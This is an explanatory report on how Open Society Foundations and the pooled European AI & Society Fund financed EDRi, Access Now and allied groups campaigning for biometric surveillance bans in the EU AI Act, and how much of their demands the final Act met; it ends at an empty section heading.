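# Open Society Foundations, the European AI &amp; Society Fund and civil society advocacy on the EU AI Act

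## Who funds Europe's digital rights campaigners, and what is Open Society's share?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, EU negotiators agreed on its content in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Throughout those years, a coalition of civil society organisations pressed the EU institutions to strengthen the law's protection of fundamental rights, and in particular to ban facial recognition and similar techniques in public places. The coalition, whose leaders included European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, won a partial ban. The Open Society Foundations (OSF), the philanthropy of the financier George Soros, provided part of the funding for the two groups' work.

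OSF funds digital rights groups in two ways. It makes grants to them directly, and it pays into the European AI & Society Fund (the Fund), which was called the European AI Fund until early 2023. Several foundations pay into this pooled fund and award its grants jointly, so nobody can trace a particular grant to a particular donor. The Fund has published the foundations' payments and the grantees' awards, and these records provide the firmest numbers on OSF's part in the campaign.

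### The campaigners and the law they wanted to change

OSF supports human rights, justice and democratic government in many countries, and AI policy in Brussels is a small part of its work. EDRi, which has an office in Brussels, is a network of 44 civil rights organisations, experts, advocates and academics in 19 countries, according to the European AI Fund's *Annual Report August 2020*, which covers the Fund's first year. Access Now works worldwide. It gives technical help to people whose digital security is at risk, makes small grants and runs RightsCon, a large annual conference on human rights and technology. It also has a team in Brussels that follows EU legislation.

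The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for a law of this kind. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of national government ministers, must then both agree to it. In the Parliament, members propose amendments in committee, and lead negotiators called rapporteurs try to assemble a majority. In the Council, national officials bargain largely out of public view. Once the Parliament and the Council have each worked out a position, their representatives meet with the Commission's in a closed negotiation called a trilogue to settle the final text, and both bodies then vote on it.

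The length of this process is itself a difficulty for small organisations. The Fund's first grants ran for 12 to 18 months, and many grantees asked about extensions in their first calls with the Fund's staff. They were using the money to hire people, and it is hard to recruit a good policy officer for a job that may end before the law is finished.

The campaign's best-known demand concerned remote biometric identification (RBI), the identification of people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. Real-time RBI does this as people pass the camera. The police might load a list of wanted people into a system that checks every face entering a railway station. Retrospective RBI, which the Act calls "post", searches recorded footage for a match, such as last week's video from the same station. A law can forbid one and allow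 the other, although both may use the same cameras.

### How the Fund works

The idea for the Fund came from a 2019 meeting of foundations at the Berlin office of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund* announced the Fund in September 2020, with backing from seven foundations: the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, the Oak Foundation, OSF and Stiftung Mercator. They wanted public interest groups, and not only large technology companies, to have a say in European AI policy, and their first call for proposals was worth €1m. In the announcement, Mozilla named EDRi and Access Now as organisations it had worked with closely for years.

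The Network of European Foundations, a Brussels association that runs joint projects for its members, hosts the European AI & Society Fund and handles its finances and administration. A steering committee of donors decides the Fund's strategy. The Fund tells prospective partners that each foundation that joins gets a seat on the committee and may join the working groups that select grantees. Under this rule, OSF, which contributed almost €595,000 in 2022, and the Mott Foundation, which contributed €44,000, each had a seat that year.

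The European AI Fund's 2020 call drew 220 applications from 28 countries. The Fund's director and a representative of the donors first reviewed the applications. A selection committee of donors then invited 32 organisations to submit full proposals. Five outside experts assessed those proposals alongside the committee, but only as advisers, and they did not attend the selection meeting. The Fund concluded that it should involve experts earlier next time and invite them to the meeting. The donors raised the budget from €1m to €1.55m and made 16 grants, about one for every 14 applicants.

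The European AI & Society Fund ran a second open call in 2022, according to the account of the year to December 2022 in its *Annual Report December 2021*. Of the 143 organisations from 33 countries that applied, 32 reached the second stage and 14 received grants, worth €1.9m in total, for the two years to November 2024. Representatives of the donors again assessed the applications with the help of five outside experts, and the steering committee approved the awards in October 2022. Donors therefore chose the grantees as a group in both rounds.

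Two elected co-chairs lead the steering committee. The first were Mark Surman of Mozilla and Swee Leng Harris of Luminate, a foundation in eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. Becky Hogge of OSF later served as a co-chair and stood down in May 2022. By the end of 2023 the co-chairs were Guillermo Beltrà, who led the technology and society team in OSF's Europe and Central Asia programme, and Carla Hustedt of Stiftung Mercator.

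The co-chairs have some influence over spending. Under the practice that the Fund recommended in 2021, its staff could approve small grants to existing grantees, and ordinary contracts, of up to €10,000. Larger amounts needed the co-chairs' approval, and if the co-chairs disagreed, the whole committee decided. OSF was not part of the working group that the Fund set up in March 2021 to plan its later funding rounds. The group consisted of the Fund's director and members from Luminate, Mercator, the Ford Foundation, Mozilla and King Baudouin.

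### What OSF paid in

OSF was the largest single contributor to the European AI & Society Fund in 2022 and 2023, the only years for which the Fund has published a breakdown by donor. The 2022 figures are payments received, while the 2023 figures, from the Fund's *Annual report 2023*, are the amounts it budgeted to receive from each partner.

| Foundation | Received 2022 (€) | Budgeted 2023 (€) |
|---|---:|---:|
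| Open Society Foundations | 594,884 | 415,372 |
| Stiftung Mercator | 250,000 | – |
| Limelight Foundation | 250,000 | – |
| Mozilla Foundation | 233,262 | – |
| Luminate | 227,211 | – |
| Oak Foundation | 200,000 | 240,000 |
| Fondation Nicolas Puech | 200,000 | – |
| King Baudouin Foundation | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Porticus | 150,000 | – |
| Robert Bosch Foundation | 150,000 | 165,000 |
| Ford Foundation | 110,529 | 113,847 |
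| Bertelsmann Stiftung | 50,000 | – |
| Charles Stewart Mott Foundation | 44,056 | 113,073 |
| MacArthur Foundation | – | 277,906 |
| Isocrates Foundation | – | 200,000 |
| Adessium Foundation | – | 150,000 |
| **Total** | **2,634,942** | **1,850,198** |

OSF's share comes to 22.6% in 2022 and 22.5% in 2023, though the similarity is partly coincidental. Partners pay on schedules set in their individual agreements with the Fund, and some payments cover more than one year. This is why Mercator, Mozilla, Luminate, Limelight and Porticus have no entry for 2023, although all five were still partners. When several large donors pay nothing in a given year, the shares of those who do pay rise. The text of the 2023 report, however, puts the partners' contributions that year at over €2m. If that is the amount received, and OSF paid what the Fund expected, OSF's share was just under 21%.

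OSF's share over several years is less precise but more reliable. The European AI & Society Fund estimated at the end of 2023 that its partners had contributed more than €7.5m since 2020. OSF paid about €1.01m of that in 2022 and 2023 alone, or some 13%. This is a minimum, since OSF was a founding donor and will have paid something in 2020 and 2021 too. OSF therefore probably supplied between an eighth and a quarter of the money over the Fund's first years. It was the largest donor but never provided close to a majority, and in 2022 the next two donors together paid nearly as much.

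### What EDRi and Access Now received

EDRi and Access Now were both in the first set of grantees and stayed on. EDRi began with €120,000 for the 18 months from April 2021. A six-month extension raised this to €160,000, and by the end of 2023 its total for April 2021 to June 2024 was €284,000. Access Now's grant rose from €100,000 to €133,333 and then to €242,989 over the same period. The totals average about €87,000 a year for EDRi and €75,000 for Access Now, enough for one or two posts in Brussels and some other costs.

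Neither EDRi nor Access Now had an unusually large share of the Fund's money. The Fund's list at the end of 2023 has 38 grants worth about €5.6m, and the two groups together account for a little over 9% of that sum. Glitch, a British charity that works against online abuse, had €309,982 and the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch had €293,338, both more than EDRi. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had the same amount as EDRi. Much of the money went to groups for whom AI was a new subject, including patients' associations, sex workers' organisations, disability groups and allies of small farmers.

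The European AI & Society Fund called its first round "targeted core funding". Core funding pays for an organisation's general work rather than a named project. The Fund described EDRi's grant as partly core funding, saying that it helped to sustain the staff who led on the AI Act and gave core support to other teams that the coalition relied on. The extension also let EDRi pass money on to its own members and partners in the coalition, so the sum in the accounts is more than EDRi spent on itself. The grants were also targeted from the start, and the donors knew what kind of advocacy they were paying for. In the project descriptions that the Fund published in 2021, EDRi undertook to seek prohibitions on uses of AI that violate fundamental rights, and Access Now undertook to advocate against live facial recognition and other forms of biometric mass surveillance, the campaigners' term for indiscriminate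 or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data in public spaces.

How much of this was OSF's money? Take its share of the pool as 22.5% and apply it to EDRi's grant:

0.225 × €284,000 = €63,900

By this calculation, OSF's notional share of the grant is about €64,000, or just under €20,000 a year. The same calculation for Access Now gives about €55,000.

These figures are only illustrations. Contributions to the Fund are pooled and the steering committee awards them jointly, so no grant can be traced to a single funder. The percentage comes from 2022 and 2023, but the grants began in 2021 and ran into 2024. The Fund also carries large amounts from one year to the next (almost €2m from 2021 into 2022), so each year's grants draw partly on earlier contributions. Using the 13% floor instead of 22.5% reduces OSF's part of EDRi's grant to about €38,000. The calculation also does not show which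 grants the committee would have dropped without OSF's money. With a smaller pool, the committee might have reduced every grant, or given EDRi the same amount and an applicant lower down the list nothing.

OSF's direct grants may well matter more than its money in the Fund for judging how far EDRi or Access Now depends on OSF. These grants do not pass through the Fund, no other donor has a say in them, and they are not included in the sums above. The €64,000 is therefore an estimate only of the OSF money that reached EDRi through the Fund. Calculating OSF's share of either group's income would mean adding each year's direct grants to the money from the Fund and dividing by the total income in the group's own accounts. Grants that cover several years or pay for work outside Europe would need careful handling.

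The two channels are not wholly independent either. The European AI & Society Fund's *Mid-term Strategy Update June 2024* (2024) lists among the Fund's achievements that several grantees received further support from its partner foundations after the Fund brought them together. It does not name the grantees or the foundations.

### OSF's retreat from the EU, and the Fund since 2023

In the summer of 2023, while the AI Act was in trilogue negotiations, OSF announced a new operating model and said it would cut its staff by at least 40%. George Soros had by then handed the chair to his son Alexander. In August, the foundation told employees that it would end large parts of its work in the European Union and move the money to other parts of the world.

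OSF stayed in the European AI & Society Fund. In June 2024 the Fund reported that, over the previous eighteen months, all its existing partners except Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Isocrates Foundation had renewed or increased their commitments, which implies that OSF had too. The Fund also mentioned "strategic shifts among key partners", without naming them. The renewal alone would be modest evidence, because the steering committee had agreed in May 2022 to support the Fund for at least three more years, and OSF may simply have been keeping a promise made before its reorganisation. The partner list of February 2026 is stronger evidence, because it still included OSF after those three years had ended.

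OSF lost its place at the head of the committee. Beltrà was still co-chair in June 2024 but by then represented Luminate. The European AI & Society Fund's news index, which runs to July, shows funders joining since February 2026 and no announcement that OSF had left. This is weak evidence that OSF stayed, because the Fund reported the exits of Bertelsmann and Isocrates in an annual report and not in news items.

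OSF's payments since 2023 are less clear than its membership, because the public summaries of the Fund's later reports give only combined totals for all partners. The Fund's *Our impact in 2024* reports more than €5m in new funding secured that year and €3.5m in new grants awarded to 45 organisations and 14 individual fellows. For 2025, the Fund's *Annual report 2025* counts 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries, and its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* gives €2.4m in new money distributed, from a record 325 proposals. The 22.5% share therefore applies only to 2022 and 2023, and OSF's share has probably shrunk since. Luminate granted another $1m in 2024, the Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij brought €1m in 2026, and new partners such as the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation have joined, so OSF would have had to raise its own payments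 considerably to keep the same share.

The Fund's totals differ from page to page, mostly because the pages date from different times. It had seven partners at its launch in September 2020, ten a year later, 13 at the end of both 2022 and 2023, 14 in June 2024, 17 at the end of that year and still 17 in February 2026. The number had reached 18 by May 2026, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, which also mentions 20 funders since 2020. That fits 18 current partners and two former ones. The Fund had awarded €1.86m by the summer of 2021, including six grants for research on technology in the pandemic, and almost €4.3m by the end of 2022. Its *About Us* page gave €13.6m in September 2026, the same figure as in May.

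A growing part of that money supports work on how the AI Act is applied. In mid-2024 the Fund set out to raise an extra €10m by the end of 2025. It proposed to spend €4m of this on a programme, Making Regulation Work, for groups that want to influence how authorities carry out the new rules or to bring complaints under them. The Fund then awarded ten grants of up to €60,000 for work on the Act's implementation, and later €2m to 15 projects that seek to hold governments, employers and companies to account for harm done with AI.

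The European AI & Society Fund's *Reclaiming AI for people, society and planet* introduces its strategy for 2026 to 2030. The three objectives are a stronger community of public interest groups, more funding for them, and closer strategic cooperation between the groups and their donors. The language is sharper than in 2020, when the founders spoke of giving civil society a real say. The Fund now wants to "break the stranglehold" of technology corporations. Its method has changed less. It offers flexible grants that let organisations keep their staff, and more targeted money for particular subjects, with climate, labour and the "social fabric" as the new areas.

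## What did the campaigners ask for in the AI Act, and how did they press for it?

EDRi started coordinating civil society groups on the AI Act in 2020, before the Commission had proposed the law and before the Fund had made its first grants. The campaign began with biometric mass surveillance, which remained its best-known subject. But by the end of 2021, the groups had demands for almost every part of the Act, including one on the greenhouse gas emissions of AI systems.

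### The case for a ban

People on a city street are anonymous to almost everyone who sees them. Remote biometric identification (RBI) removes that anonymity by putting a name to each face. When the campaign launched its petition, Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, compared the technology to online tracking. He said it would "eradicate the few remaining refuges of privacy", as quoted in Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future*.

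The second argument is that the loss of anonymity can deter protest. People who know that the police can identify everyone at a demonstration may stay at home, even if no officer ever looks at the pictures. Campaigners call this a chilling effect. In May 2022, 53 organisations made this argument in an open letter to members of the European Parliament (MEPs), which the free expression group ARTICLE 19 (2022) published. They said that in Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong, the fear of RBI had sometimes been enough to suppress opposition.

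Campaigners also argued that the technology discriminates in two ways. Systems make mistakes, and the 53 organisations pointed to wrongful arrests. Authorities can also aim an accurate system at a particular group, as China has done with the Uyghurs. More accurate software would reduce the mistakes but not the targeting, and it would worsen the loss of anonymity. A minimum standard of accuracy would therefore not have satisfied the campaigners.

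In a letter to the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, dated 1 April 2021, 52 organisations explained why they thought the EU's existing restrictions on the use of biometric data were not enough. They objected to two exemptions, according to Statewatch's copy of the letter, *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids the processing of biometric data but makes an exception for consent, and the signatories said that operators of surveillance systems were claiming consent that people had not really given. A separate directive lets the police process such data where "strictly necessary" and where EU or national law provides for it. A government can meet the second condition by passing a law, and the signatories said that Denmark had done so for the surveillance of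 football crowds.

Their other example came from Italy, where campaigners had stopped the use of facial recognition in the city of Como, only to see Turin introduce it. Groups with few staff had to discover each system and then fight it through complaints or in court. They wanted a rule that would prevent authorities from installing these systems at all.

Much of this argument is about weak enforcement, which a defender of the existing law could answer by calling for stronger regulators. The campaigners' more basic claim was that scanning everybody in a public place is disproportionate whatever the safeguards. That depends on how much weight one gives to privacy and to safety, so evidence of past abuses can't settle it. The petition's organisers cited an EU survey in which 83% of Europeans opposed sharing their face data with authorities, though some of those people might still want the police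 to use facial recognition to search for a murderer.

### The case for police use, and the reply

Police forces and national governments wanted to keep RBI for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and tracing suspects in serious crimes, and the Commission's draft made exceptions for such purposes. Their case is strongest when a search is urgent and narrow. If somebody abducts a child, officers cannot watch every station camera in a large city, but software could compare the faces on all of them with a photograph. A judge could approve the search in advance and limit it to certain places and hours. A further argument for retrospective RBI is that police will go through the recordings after an attack anyway, and software does it faster.

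The campaigners replied that even a search with a narrow purpose is broad, because the system has to scan everyone who passes to find one child. In Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, the organisers warned that this would turn all people into potential suspects. The 53 organisations added that the draft's exceptions were so wide that the supposed ban gave a legal basis to practices that data protection law should already prevent. An exception for emergencies also requires cameras and software to be in place beforehand, and these can then be used for other purposes.

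This is a good argument against permanent camera networks. It is less convincing against a single, judge-approved search for an abducted child, where the intrusion is brief and the search could save a life. The campaigners mostly answered such cases with the general principle, and did not try to show that the search would fail or that the judge's control would be worthless.

Their own demand became stricter. In April 2021 they wanted to ban "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses, and accepted that other uses might pass a strict test of necessity. That wording left room to argue about whether a search for a named suspect was arbitrary. By November they wanted to ban all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, including such searches. They did not object to unlocking a phone or using a passport gate, where people knowingly present their faces to confirm who they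 are.

### Reclaim Your Face and the petition

Campaigners in five European countries launched Reclaim Your Face in November 2020. Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* lists earlier successes in Italy, Greece, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Serbia that they hoped to build on. In January 2021, EDRi and 61 other organisations wrote to the Commission. According to Biometric Update's *Open letter urges strong regulation on AI and biometrics by European Commission*, they wanted limits on biometric surveillance, worker monitoring, systems that infer people's sensitive characteristics and thoughts, and the manipulation of behaviour. A letter from 116 MEPs supported them. The letter to Reynders followed in April, three weeks before the Commission published its draft.

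Meanwhile, on 17 February 2021, the campaign had begun collecting signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition that the Commission must answer if it gets one million valid signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. It had more than 43,500 signatures by 1 April and about 71,000 by May 2022. When the initiative closed on 1 August 2022, it had "almost 80 thousand", according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). This was about 8% of the one million needed, although the Commission had extended the usual 12 months to more than 17 because of the pandemic.

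The organisers blamed the shortfall on their refusal to use targeted advertising on social media. They wrote that only six of the 90 initiatives started up to then had reached a million signatures, and that all six had used such advertising. This may well be part of the explanation, but over half of the signatures came in the first six weeks, which suggests that the member groups reached their own supporters quickly and then found few others. In a news item listed on its *EU AI Act* page, EDRi later credited the campaign with a quarter of a million supporters. That is more than three times the number of signatures, so it must include other kinds of support.

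The petition was cheap: its organisers declared €46,786 in funding, of which €2,000 came from the German group Digitalcourage and the rest from EDRi. EDRi paid €27,449 before its grant from the Fund began in April 2021, so that part cannot have come from the grant. The declaration names only the organisations that paid the campaign, so the money may have come from OSF's direct support or from another donor.

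Collecting signatures also gave the groups a reason to work together. The coalition grew to 76 organisations from 20 EU countries, including a football supporters' association and the trade union federation UNI Europa. It trained more than 80 volunteers to collect signatures on paper. Several members also brought legal complaints. After complaints by campaigners, the Italian and Greek data protection authorities each imposed a €20m fine on Clearview AI, an American company that built a face database from pictures on the internet.

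### The joint statement of November 2021

Ten organisations drafted the coalition's full programme: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works, Bits of Freedom, the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials, the migrants' rights network PICUM and the consumer group ANEC. They launched it on 30 November 2021. The main demands, in Amnesty International's copy of *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), were these:

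| Subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| RBI in publicly accessible spaces | A ban on real-time and retrospective use by any public or private actor, without exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | A ban on systems that claim to infer emotions or mental states from bodily or behavioural data |
| Biometric categorisation | A ban on tracking, sorting or judging people in public spaces, and on sorting them anywhere by protected characteristics, sensitive data or gender identity |
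| Predictive policing | A ban on predictions, profiles and risk assessments by police and criminal justice authorities that aim to predict crimes |
| Migration control | A ban on profiling and risk assessment that restricts the right to asylum or makes procedures unfair; high-risk status for systems that predict migration; no exemption for the EU's large databases |
| Impact assessment | A duty on users of every high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights before each deployment, and to enter the results in a public database |
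| Individual rights | A right not to face banned or non-compliant systems, and a right to a clear explanation of decisions made with AI |
| Complaints and redress | An effective remedy for individuals and groups, and a right for public interest organisations to make complaints that trigger an investigation |

The Commission's draft placed most duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and few on users, the companies and authorities that use them. But a developer cannot know every setting in which customers will use a product, so the signatories wanted users to carry out impact assessments that identify the people affected and assess the risks to them. They also wanted a way to add to the list of banned practices, since the draft allowed updates only to the list of high-risk systems, and only under its eight existing headings.

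Sarah Chander, then a senior policy adviser at EDRi, gave Computer Weekly a shorter list of minimum demands: a full ban on biometric identification in public and on predictive policing, impact assessments before use, and redress for people harmed by AI systems.

The best figure for how many organisations had signed the statement at its launch is 120, but accounts differ. The text refers to 114, while the numbered list below it has 120 names. The European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021) gives 115 on launch day, and EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) mentions EDRi and 119 others. The Fund later counted 123, and the list on EDRi's page now contains 124. Organisations probably kept signing after the drafters had finished the text.

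Six of the ten drafters already had grants from the European AI & Society Fund: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Panoptykon, PICUM and ANEC. Fair Trials and the European Disability Forum received theirs a year later, in November 2022. Bits of Freedom and epicenter.works are not on the Fund's lists of grantees for those two rounds, but EDRi shared part of its grant with members and partners, which may have included them. Of the 120 organisations on the launch list, 12 had a grant from the Fund at the time and five more received one in the 2022 round.

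OSF signed through the Open Society European Policy Institute, its EU policy office in Brussels, which is number 96 on the list. OSF therefore publicly supported the same demands as the groups it helped finance. The Fund's lists don't show how many other signatories received direct grants from OSF.

### Amendments and meetings

EDRi coordinated a core group of organisations that divided up the work on the Act and agreed common positions. They wrote article-by-article amendments that were ready for MEPs to submit. The European AI & Society Fund reported that MEPs had tabled (formally proposed) all of Access Now's amendments, many through one or both of the lead negotiators, though the Parliament could still reject them. One grantee told the Fund that it had gained access to politicians across the political spectrum because it could point out technical errors in the draft.

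In May 2022, Reclaim Your Face groups from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium met MEPs, including the two lead negotiators, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei. In their letter that month, the 53 organisations asked for the ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) to cover private actors and retrospective use, and for its exceptions to be deleted. They defined "remote" to cover any camera able to scan several people without their knowledge, and said a warning notice would not change this. Only four of the 53 had a grant from the Fund at the time: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Panoptykon.

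Tudorache then announced that he would propose amendments for a more comprehensive ban. Reclaim Your Face presented this as a result of the campaign, but also wrote that he had listened to colleagues in a majority of the Parliament's political groups.

### Emotion recognition and disability

The core group also worked with organisations that knew little about digital rights law but a lot about the people AI might harm. Disabled people, for example, objected that emotion recognition assumes everyone's face shows feelings in much the same way, which is not true of many autistic people. Campaigners also argued that the technology had no reliable scientific basis, and Marda and Jakubowska, of ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, linked it to the persecution of Uyghurs in China.

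Access Now and EDRi worked on emotion recognition with the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Council of Autistic People*, the four opposed what they saw as ableist claims by large technology companies and demanded safeguards in the Act. The disability organisations also wanted AI that helps disabled people, so they were hard to dismiss as opponents of technology, and this gave the coalition authority it would otherwise have lacked.

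All four have received grants from the Fund, but the money did not create the whole alliance. The European Disability Forum helped draft the 2021 statement, which demanded an outright ban, before its own grant began. In its guide to the Act, the European Disability Forum (2024) thanked EDRi's core group for supporting its advocacy.

### #ProtectNotSurveil

A separate coalition on migration grew out of a working group within EDRi's wider alliance, whose members collected cases of harm and drafted joint amendments. By the end of 2021 they had found that migration was relevant to many parts of the Act, including the rules on transparency and on testing new systems. They also met resistance from allies. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Caterina Rodelli of Access Now recalled that some people in the digital rights field did not regard migration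 as a digital rights issue.

The group took the name #ProtectNotSurveil and opened a website in February 2023. Scoop's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* lists the bans the group wanted, among them bans on automated risk assessments, "lie detectors" and systems that predict migration in order to prevent it. The 2021 statement had asked only for predictive systems to be classed as high-risk, so here too the demands had become stricter. An open letter on migration was signed by 195 organisations and individuals.

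EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice formed the steering group. The Fund had supported the first three since 2021, but Equinox received no grant in the 2021 or 2022 round. Seven of the coalition's 14 member organisations received grants in those rounds. The Fund has since paid for the coalition's work more directly. Its *Grantee Database* includes a grant to EDRi from January 2026 that covers EDRi's part in leading #ProtectNotSurveil.

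### Letters to the Council

The Council was harder to reach than the Parliament because the campaigners had to follow the positions of 27 governments. AlgorithmWatch supplied information on the German government's position. Before the Council settled its own position, 11 organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International's technology team, wrote to ask for stronger protection of fundamental rights, according to the European Disability Forum.

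The letters became more frequent once the trilogue began in the summer of 2023. In Amnesty International's *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (2023), the coalition repeated its demands for bans and told the negotiators to reject a blanket exemption that the Council had added. In September, more than 100 groups and individuals wrote about policing, migration and national security. According to Biometric Update's *Civil society groups want broader restrictions on biometrics use in AI Act*, they wanted the ban on remote biometric identification to cover border areas and wanted to stop European companies from exporting systems banned in the EU. In another letter, over 115 signatories warned that a loophole would let companies avoid the rules for high-risk systems.

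By October the campaigners were mainly defending what the Parliament had already adopted. They urged Benifei and Tudorache to hold firm, and Access Now's *European Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* criticised "dangerous loopholes" for law enforcement in the Council's texts. Before one of the trilogue meetings, 16 organisations also appealed to the Council's representatives to regulate the use of AI by police, migration and national security authorities.

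## What does the final Act say, and how much of what they asked for is in it?

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. The Commission had proposed four bans in 2021, which *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) lists as manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain kinds of social scoring, and some real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) by police. The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, had eight. All four additions dealt with subjects the campaigners had raised, though most were narrower than they wanted. The campaigners did not get their main demand, a ban without exceptions on RBI in public places.

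### Real-time identification by the police

Article 5(1)(h), in the final text published by the Council of the EU, forbids the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The ban covers only use, while most of the Act's other bans also cover selling a system, so a European company may still make and export this technology. It also covers only law enforcement, so a supermarket that scans its customers' faces has to comply with the GDPR instead. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so the police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few moments before running a search.

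There are three exceptions, which apply only where the use is strictly necessary. The police may use the technology to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to act against a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for someone suspected or convicted of an offence that is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Annex II includes murder, rape, kidnapping, and organised or armed robbery.

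Under Article 5(5), the exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing police to use real-time RBI. The law must specify which of the three purposes, and which of the listed offences, police may use it for. The member state must send these rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. Any member state may also pass stricter rules than the Act's.

A police force in a country that has passed such a law must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. In an emergency, registration can come later. For each use, the police also need permission from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must find the use necessary, proportionate and strictly limited in time, place and persons. In urgent cases, the police may start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If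 the request is rejected, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, so they may not scan a demonstration to find out who came. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone. They must report each use to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and to the data protection authority. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures.

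These limits seriously restrict whom the police can look for, but they do little for everyone else in the crowd. The system still has to scan those people's faces, which was the campaigners' basic objection.

The limits on police use of RBI also don't bind every country equally. The EU adopted them partly under its data protection powers, and Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from some EU rules on policing. Denmark is therefore not bound by the limits, and Ireland is only partly bound. Denmark was one of the countries whose practices the campaigners complained about in 2021.

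### Retrospective identification

The Act treats retrospective RBI as high-risk, so it is legal, but the supplier and the user have duties. Article 26(10) requires the police to get permission from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, when they use it to search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. The Article doesn't limit these searches to a list of offences or to crimes with a minimum sentence.

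The police don't need permission for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" on the basis of objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This is a large gap, because identifying an unknown person from their face is one of the main reasons for using the technology. The Act does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or a missing person. The police must record each use in the case file and report on their use every year.

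### The four texts compared

The last column compares the final Act with the demands in the 2021 joint statement. It does not measure the campaign's influence, since the Commission's draft already contained a partial ban on real-time RBI.

| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Same, with wider exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Partly met |
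| Retrospective RBI | High-risk | High-risk | Ban, except with a judge's permission after certain serious crimes | High-risk; police need permission for some searches | Refused |
| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police and border use | Same | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
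| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people | Same | Ban on sorting by sensitive or protected traits | Ban on inferring listed traits, such as race, political opinions and sexual orientation | Partly met |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | High-risk | Ban on predictions from profiling, including past behaviour | Ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality | Partly met |
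| Face-image scraping | No specific rule | No specific rule | Ban on untargeted scraping | Ban on untargeted scraping | Met |
| Migration and national security exemptions | Several border uses high-risk; exemption for military use and existing EU databases | Same, plus an exemption for national security | More border uses high-risk; no national security exemption | Several border uses high-risk; exemption for military use and national security | Refused |
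| Impact assessments | None | None | Almost all users of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers | Partly met |
| Complaint rights | None | Complaint to an authority | Complaint, appeal to a court and right to an explanation | Complaint and right to an explanation | Partly met |

Some of the partial successes are smaller than they look. The ban on emotion recognition leaves out the police and border guards, who have the most power over the people they observe. The ban on predictive policing is limited by the word "solely", so it may no longer apply if officers add one relevant fact about a person to a profile. It also does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen. The ban on biometric categorisation does not mention gender identity, which the campaigners wanted included, and it exempts the sorting of biometric data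 in law enforcement.

Article 27 adds a duty, absent from the Commission's draft, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The organisation using the AI system must describe who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and what the organisation will do if that happens. Campaigners had asked for an assessment before each deployment, but the Act requires one only before first use and exempts most private companies. An employer that uses AI to sort job applications, for example, must do an assessment only if it is a public body or provides a public service.

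Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. This includes organisations, as the campaigners had asked. But the authority only has to take complaints into account. The campaigners had wanted complaints to trigger an investigation, and the Parliament had proposed a right to go to court if the authority did nothing.

The national security exemption may prove the most important refusal. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. A government could therefore try to avoid the Act's bans by calling its surveillance of a protest movement national security. The word "exclusively" gives some protection, because a system that the police also use for ordinary crime has to comply.

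The campaigners got one concession on migration. The Commission had wanted to exempt AI systems already in use in the EU's large migration and police databases, unless a later change in the law significantly altered them. The final Act requires these systems to comply by the end of 2030.

### A robbery suspect in a railway station

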